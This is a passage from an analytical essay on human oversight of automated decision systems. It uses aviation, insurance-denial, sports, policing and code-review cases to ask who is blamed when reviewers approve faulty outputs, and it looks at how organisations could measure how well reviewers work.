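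Unlike in Tempe, the criminal penalties here fell on the people who had set the reviewers' working conditions. But the crew and the controller were dead, so nobody knows whether a court would have convicted them too. The year before, a Japanese controller had mixed up two flights, and one crew followed the mistaken instruction instead of TCAS. The airliners narrowly missed each other, but about 100 people were injured. Japanese courts convicted the trainee controller and the supervisor.

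After the Überlingen collision, international rules made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. A crew that followed the controller instead would have a much weaker excuse today.

### Health insurers and mass approvals

The people in these accidents each faced a single emergency, whereas reviewers at health insurers approve thousands of outputs a month. The insurance disputes are about whether those reviewers make any decision at all.

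In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that the American insurer Cigna uses to flag claims in which a test or treatment doesn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. A company doctor then signs the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

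Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. But the patient may still get the bill.

Customers sued Cigna in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. The plaintiffs argue that their insurance plans require a medical director to decide whether care is medically necessary, and that a doctor who signs whatever the software flags hasn't made that decision.

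The dispute at UnitedHealth is about nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. Such a target gives employees a strong reason to accept estimates they doubt.

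One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to his family's lawsuit, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and the family paid about $150,000 over the following year, until he died. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only helps staff plan care, and that doctors make the coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

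The lawsuit alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal a refusal win about nine times in ten. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would be two appeals in every 1,000 refusals, most likely both successful. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so we can't infer from their success rate how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong.

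In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. He let the plaintiffs continue to argue that the company had broken its contract, because its documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

Both sets of plaintiffs sued the insurers rather than the doctors who signed the refusals, which is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone. The insurers cite the doctors' signatures as proof that a human decided, while the customers argue that the doctors did so little that the insurers broke their promise. The doctors have also caused no visible accident, so the public has no single moment of failure to blame on one of them.

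### A switched-off line caller at Wimbledon

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with an electronic system that tracks the ball and signals when it lands out. On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball that landed clearly long. The system made no call. The umpire stopped play and, without a tracking result, ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

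The club said the system's operators had switched it off by mistake on part of the court for one game. The system missed three balls in that time. The umpire called two of them out himself, although nobody had told him the tracking was off.

The umpire was in effect the reviewer. He had the authority to make the third call as well, but he had no reason to doubt that the system was working, and its silence normally means the ball is in. Ordering a replay was a kind of delay, and Pavlyuchenkova lost a point she had won because of it.

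The next day the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, blamed "human error" and said the club had removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking. There was human error, but the system's designers had also let an operator switch it off in the middle of a match without the umpire knowing. The club evidently thought the design was part of the problem, because it changed the system.

Without the switch, an operator can't repeat the mistake or be blamed for failing to use it. But removing the switch doesn't make the system reliable. Two days after the first failure, the system called a fault in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov. The club said the software hadn't registered the start of the point because a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court when Fritz began to serve. The umpire had to step in again and order a replay.

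### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It relied on a West Midlands Police report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told Members of Parliament that his force didn't use AI and that the mistake had come from an internet search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the fictitious match, and the force had put it in the report without checking it properly.

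This approval is harder to excuse than Vasquez's or the Tupolev crew's, because the police weren't facing an emergency and anyone could have looked up the fixture in a minute or two. But the head of the force, Guildford, lost his job, not the officer who had used Copilot. He retired within days of the home secretary saying she no longer had confidence in him.

The AI error was only one of the reasons Guildford left. The police inspectorate had found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force was affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Guildford had also given Parliament a false account of where the match came from. Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, likewise made her position worse by not mentioning AI at first. Both might have fared better if they had admitted the AI's role at once.

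### What a few famous cases can't show

These cases are a poor guide to how often reviewers get the blame, because they aren't a fair sample. Suppose that out of 1,000 accidents, the human operator takes most of the blame in 100. If the press covers half of those but only 5% of the rest, it will report on 50 accidents in which the operator took the blame and 45 in which they didn't. A reader would think that operators usually take the blame, when it happens one time in ten. (These figures are invented, and the bias could also run the other way, since a $243 million verdict against a carmaker attracts plenty of coverage too.)

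Settlements hide how responsibility fell in many other cases. Uber's settlement over the Tempe crash kept the most important question about it out of court. Companies have more reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, so the cases that reach a verdict may make developers and deployers look less responsible than they are. Reviewers' successes also rarely make the news.

The cases also don't show why Tempe ended with the conviction of a driver and Überlingen with the conviction of managers. They differ in country, technology, number of deaths and whether the operators survived, and any of these might explain the different results. To find the usual pattern, researchers would need a complete set of similar incidents, such as every crash of a supervised test car in one state, including those that ended in a private settlement or with no claim.

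| Case | What the system did | What the person could know and do | Who faced punishment or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Detected a pedestrian but didn't predict her path or brake | An attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds to react; Vasquez was looking down | Vasquez got three years' probation. Uber settled with the family and faced no charges. |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, 2019 crash | Didn't stop the car while the driver was pressing the accelerator | McGee could have watched the road, but was looking for his phone | The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and ordered it to pay $242.57 million; its appeal was pending in August 2026. McGee settled. |
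| Überlingen, 2002 | Correctly told the Tupolev's crew to climb | The crew had 36 seconds and a contrary order from the controller | Three managers got suspended prison sentences and a fourth employee a fine. Skyguide and the makers of TCAS paid families. |
| Cigna, 2022 claims | Flagged claims for refusal | Doctors could open the files, but spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim | Customers sued Cigna, and a judge let part of the case continue in March 2025. |
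| UnitedHealth, lawsuit filed in 2023 | Estimated how long patients would need care | Staff could depart from the estimate, but reportedly had targets to stay close to it | Patients' families sued UnitedHealth, and a judge let the contract claims continue in February 2025. |
| Wimbledon, 2025 | Made no call, because operators had switched it off | The umpire could call the ball himself, but didn't know the system was off | The club blamed "human error" and removed the switch. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game. |
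| West Midlands Police, 2025–26 | Invented a football match | Officers could have checked the fixture in minutes | The chief constable retired, partly over other errors and his false account to Parliament. |

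## How should an organisation evaluate its reviewers?

Employers have to judge reviewers all the time, including the many who have never had an accident, whereas courts and newspapers usually look at a reviewer only after something has gone wrong. If a hospital bases a pharmacist's pay on a poor measure, she has a reason to score well on it even when that is worse for patients.

Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but a speed target rewards approval, because approving takes one click and checking takes minutes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example from Australia. From 2016 to 2019, a scheme called Robodebt compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, and often issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but their performance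 targets favoured volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is easy to collect, but managers can distort it. Reviewers will approve outputs they doubt if managers want a high rate, as UnitedHealth's reportedly did, and they can override a few outputs at random if managers want some disagreement as proof of independence. In other cases the rate mostly reflects what managers allow. Polish employment advisers could formally override software that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

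### Police and the VioGén score

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers could raise the level but not lower it.

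The EDPS states that an external audit found officers following VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) also presents the figure as a finding of that audit, which was carried out by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. That publication came out five years before the version of the questionnaire that Eticas examined.

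Eticas concludes from the agreement rate that officers are handing their judgment over to the system. That may be right, but a good tool would produce the same rate. Suppose 5% of the scores are too low. An officer who studies every case and raises exactly those scores agrees with the system 95% of the time, and so does an officer who raises one score in twenty at random. The rule against lowering scores makes the rate even harder to interpret, because an officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, which counts as agreement.

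AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says both that the system performs reasonably well and that some officers rely on it blindly.

A change in the agreement rate can be more informative than the rate itself. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If the software and the mix of cases stayed the same, the officers must have agreed more often because they had less time or took less care.

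Some scores were badly wrong. Sanz Gallardo reports that partners or former partners killed 55 women after a police assessment had rated their risk as low or negligible. Those deaths don't show whether an attentive officer could have spotted the error, since victims often hold back information because they are afraid or depend on the man for money. To find out, researchers would need to compare cases in which officers raised the score with similar cases in which they didn't. But the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. Eticas had to work from interviews and public records of killings.

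The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced an overhaul in January 2025. The new version drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to collect more information about the woman's circumstances. Officers will have more information to base an override on, but the agreement rate still won't show whether their overrides are good decisions.

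### A scorecard for three reviewers

The accuracy of final decisions seems like a fairer measure, but it can also reward the wrong reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B catches 30 of the errors but wrongly overrides 40 correct outputs. Reviewer C overrides 70 outputs picked at random, which on average catches 3.5 errors. A missed error costs 10 units and a wrong override costs 1. (These figures are invented, and they assume that overriding a wrong output always puts it right.)

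| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Errors missed | 50 | 20 | 46.5 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 40 | 66.5 |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 94% | 88.7% |
| Total cost | 500 | 240 | 531.5 |

Reviewer A has the best accuracy without doing any work, but A's mistakes do more than twice as much harm as B's. B and C have the same agreement rate, even though C does more harm than A.

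Compared with A, B prevents 30 missed errors but adds 40 wrong overrides, so it stays ahead as long as a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong override. B's checks also take time, and they are worthwhile only if that time is valued at less than 0.26 units per output.

The employer should decide how serious each kind of error is and tell its reviewers. The EDPS points out that wrongly blocking a payment annoys a bank's customer, whereas missing a breast cancer can kill a patient. If the employer doesn't state its priorities, reviewers will guess them. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness whether those interests were explicit or only implied.

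Counting accidents would hardly distinguish A from B. If one missed error in 100 leads to a visible accident, A has a 61% chance of reviewing all 1,000 outputs without an accident, and B has an 82% chance. About one time in nine, B will have an accident and A won't. Outcome bias could then make the rest of B's work look worse too.

### The missing outcomes

To fill in the scorecard, the employer has to know which 50 outputs were wrong. It usually can't, because it sees only the result of the decision that was made. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime or missed a hearing if released.

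Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and could override the recommendation. One simple approach is to assume first that every detained defendant would have behaved if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to be useful.

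The researchers got a better estimate because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released more of them than others. Take all the defendants whose risk scores fall below a certain cutoff, and suppose that the judges' results look like this (the figures are invented):

- Judges who release 70% of these defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release.
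- Judges who release 80% see misconduct from 14%.
- Judges who release 90% see misconduct from 16%.

If the line continues, releasing everyone in the group would lead to misconduct by 18% of them. This estimates the result of letting the algorithm make the decisions and release everyone below the cutoff.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cutoffs to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Without that step, a lenient judge would look less skilled than a strict one simply because releasing more people usually means releasing riskier ones.

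With the judges' release rates held constant, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random, and only 10% outperformed the algorithm.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An employer who rewarded judges for overriding either rarely or often would therefore not have picked out the good ones.

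The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

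The method has two main weaknesses. It requires extending the line beyond the release rates of real judges, although other ways of drawing the line gave similar results. It also considers only misconduct, as local law requires of bail judges. In many other jobs, reviewers have several legitimate aims, and the method would make a reviewer who pursued aims other than the one measured look unskilled.

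Few employers have enough randomly assigned cases to copy this approach. A hospital could instead ask a second specialist to re-examine a random sample of outputs, including approvals and overrides. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that such checks find harm only after the decision has taken effect and can miss errors affecting people outside the sample. The second specialist may also be wrong, especially in cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed.

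### Measuring what the reviewer adds

The EDPS called in 2025 for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works. It has since published a checklist to help organisations assess whether oversight can work effectively, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). But a reviewer who can catch errors doesn't necessarily do so, and an employer needs other methods to find out whether the reviewer does.

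One method is to record the reviewer's own view before showing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while the others had to enter their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers, and they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first didn't make them slower overall.

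Delaying the AI's answers didn't make the radiologists more accurate either. The AI was better than they were at this task, so those who saw its answers from the start gained accuracy by following it, but only slightly, because they also copied its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which experts often disagreed, and each group had only about ten people, so the result may not hold for ordinary work.

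The case for recording a reviewer's first view is stronger when the aim is to evaluate reviewers. If a radiologist marks a bleed and then deletes the mark because the AI found nothing, the record shows a possible case of automation bias. Without the first answer, the error would look the same as if the radiologist had never seen the bleed. A recorded first view may also help the radiologist in court, as the experiment with mock jurors suggested. But if the employer penalises changes of mind, reviewers may stick to their first answers, as Almog's freelancers did.

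An employer can also plant errors. The right answer is known in those cases, so the missing-outcome problem doesn't arise. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that occasionally adds a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a bag. The screener then learns whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends such tests to keep reviewers alert, but gives no figures on how much they help.

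A hospital that plants errors to test its pharmacists needs software that stops a planted dose from reaching a patient if the pharmacist approves it. The hospital should also plant correct doses that look unusual, because otherwise a pharmacist who rejects everything odd will get full marks. It needs many tests, too. If a pharmacist catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so the hospital can't conclude that a colleague who caught 35 is better. Even a precise score would only measure how well she catches the kinds of error the hospital thought to plant.

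Logs of time spent take less work to collect, and can reveal reviews that can't have happened, such as Cigna's, which took 1.2 seconds each. They are much less useful for showing that a review was careful, since the freelancers in Almog's study spent longer when they were observed but didn't become more accurate.

Requiring written reasons gives an auditor more evidence, but it can also distort decisions. If the software asks for a reason only when the pharmacist overrides, approval becomes the easier choice, which adds to any defensive approval. The hospital could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. It would still have to read the reasons, since Kentucky's judges could satisfy a similar rule by writing "flight risk".

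### Learning from mistakes

When a reviewer makes a harmful mistake, the employer can ask a panel to judge the decision without telling it the outcome. The experiments on outcome bias give good reason to do this, although they didn't test such panels. The panel should see only what the reviewer saw at the time. It also needs to judge ordinary cases in the same batch, because if it receives only accidents, it will know that every case ended badly.

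A panel can only judge the mistakes it hears about, and reviewers who fear punishment have a reason to hide theirs. To reduce that fear in US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots and other staff. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents they were involved in.

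The EDPS wants a similar approach to automated decisions. It argues that the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, confusing instruments or pressure from the airline, and that organisations should look for such causes when a reviewer fails. If a controller misses an alert because there were too many to handle, investigators should ask why there were so many. The EDPS offers no evidence on how many accidents this would prevent. A hospital that tries this approach should not consider how many reports a pharmacist files when evaluating her, or she will stop reporting.

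Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, think that organisations can also learn from blame itself. They accept that blaming an AI system for harm can help institutions escape responsibility. But they argue that the public's complaints still contain clues about what went wrong, and sort these complaints into three types:

- **Ignorance**, such as "I don't know how it works", suggests that the system needs to be easier to understand.
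- **Diminished control**, such as "I couldn't change what it decided", suggests that people need more power to intervene.
- **Condemnation**, such as "the AI is unethical", suggests that the system has crossed a moral or safety limit, so the organisation has to reconsider the rules for its use as well as the technology.

A hospital could read its reviewers' complaints in the same way. If several pharmacists write that they couldn't change a dose, the hospital should check the software before disciplining any of them. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether organisations that do this have fewer accidents.

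An emphasis on learning could weaken accountability. A pharmacist who habitually approves doses without reading them might escape discipline by reporting one such approval. The manager who gave her ten seconds per dose might call the result a system failure and so avoid blame for setting that limit. Killoran and Park still want investigators to trace blame to the people who designed, deployed and governed the system.

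The aviation scheme could be the basis for a compromise for reviewers. The hospital could protect anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, but still discipline people for recklessness or concealment and leave the patient free to claim compensation. Deciding which mistakes were honest is the hard part. If the manager who set the ten-second limit decides, the pharmacist has little reason to trust the promise of protection.

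### Twice as many outputs to review

Most of these methods take time, and AI can leave reviewers with less time for each output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

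The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
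|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same developer, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

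The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure because they miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. The company's target, merged pull requests, measured the increase in output but not the decline in human review. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They recommend adding targets for how many changes humans review and how thoroughly, while keeping the one for output.

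When the time per output shrinks, a reviewer can check everything quickly or some things properly. Suppose she has 500 minutes for 200 outputs, and needs an average of five minutes to find an error that is there. Half the outputs are risky, and 8% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest, which makes ten errors in all. If she spends two and a half minutes on every output, Lijo's model of checking predicts that she will find 3.9 of the errors. If she spends five minutes on each risky output and skips the rest, she will find 5.1. (These figures are invented too.)

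Skipping half the outputs is the better plan here, but she can't honestly sign for the ones she didn't read. Whoever decided to release those without review should sign for that decision and have evidence that the error rate is low enough. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without a human, and to track the code that humans no longer review.

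An organisation can also save reviewers time by making authors prove that their work is sound. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) argues that developers should submit code with evidence such as test results, so that reviewers can concentrate on its risks and purpose. The reviewer's approval would then mean that the evidence was good enough, which is quicker to establish than whether every line is correct. But if the same AI wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer in a hurry can also approve test results without reading them, just as they can with code.

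Sign-offs would also be more informative if they recorded what the reviewer had done. Instead of a single "approve" button, the pharmacist could have one for "checked against the patient's records" and another for "within the usual range for this drug". If she had only ten seconds and no kidney results, she could truthfully press only the second. The hospital would then know how many doses had reached patients without a full check, and nobody could later treat her approval as a claim that she had checked the patient's kidney results.
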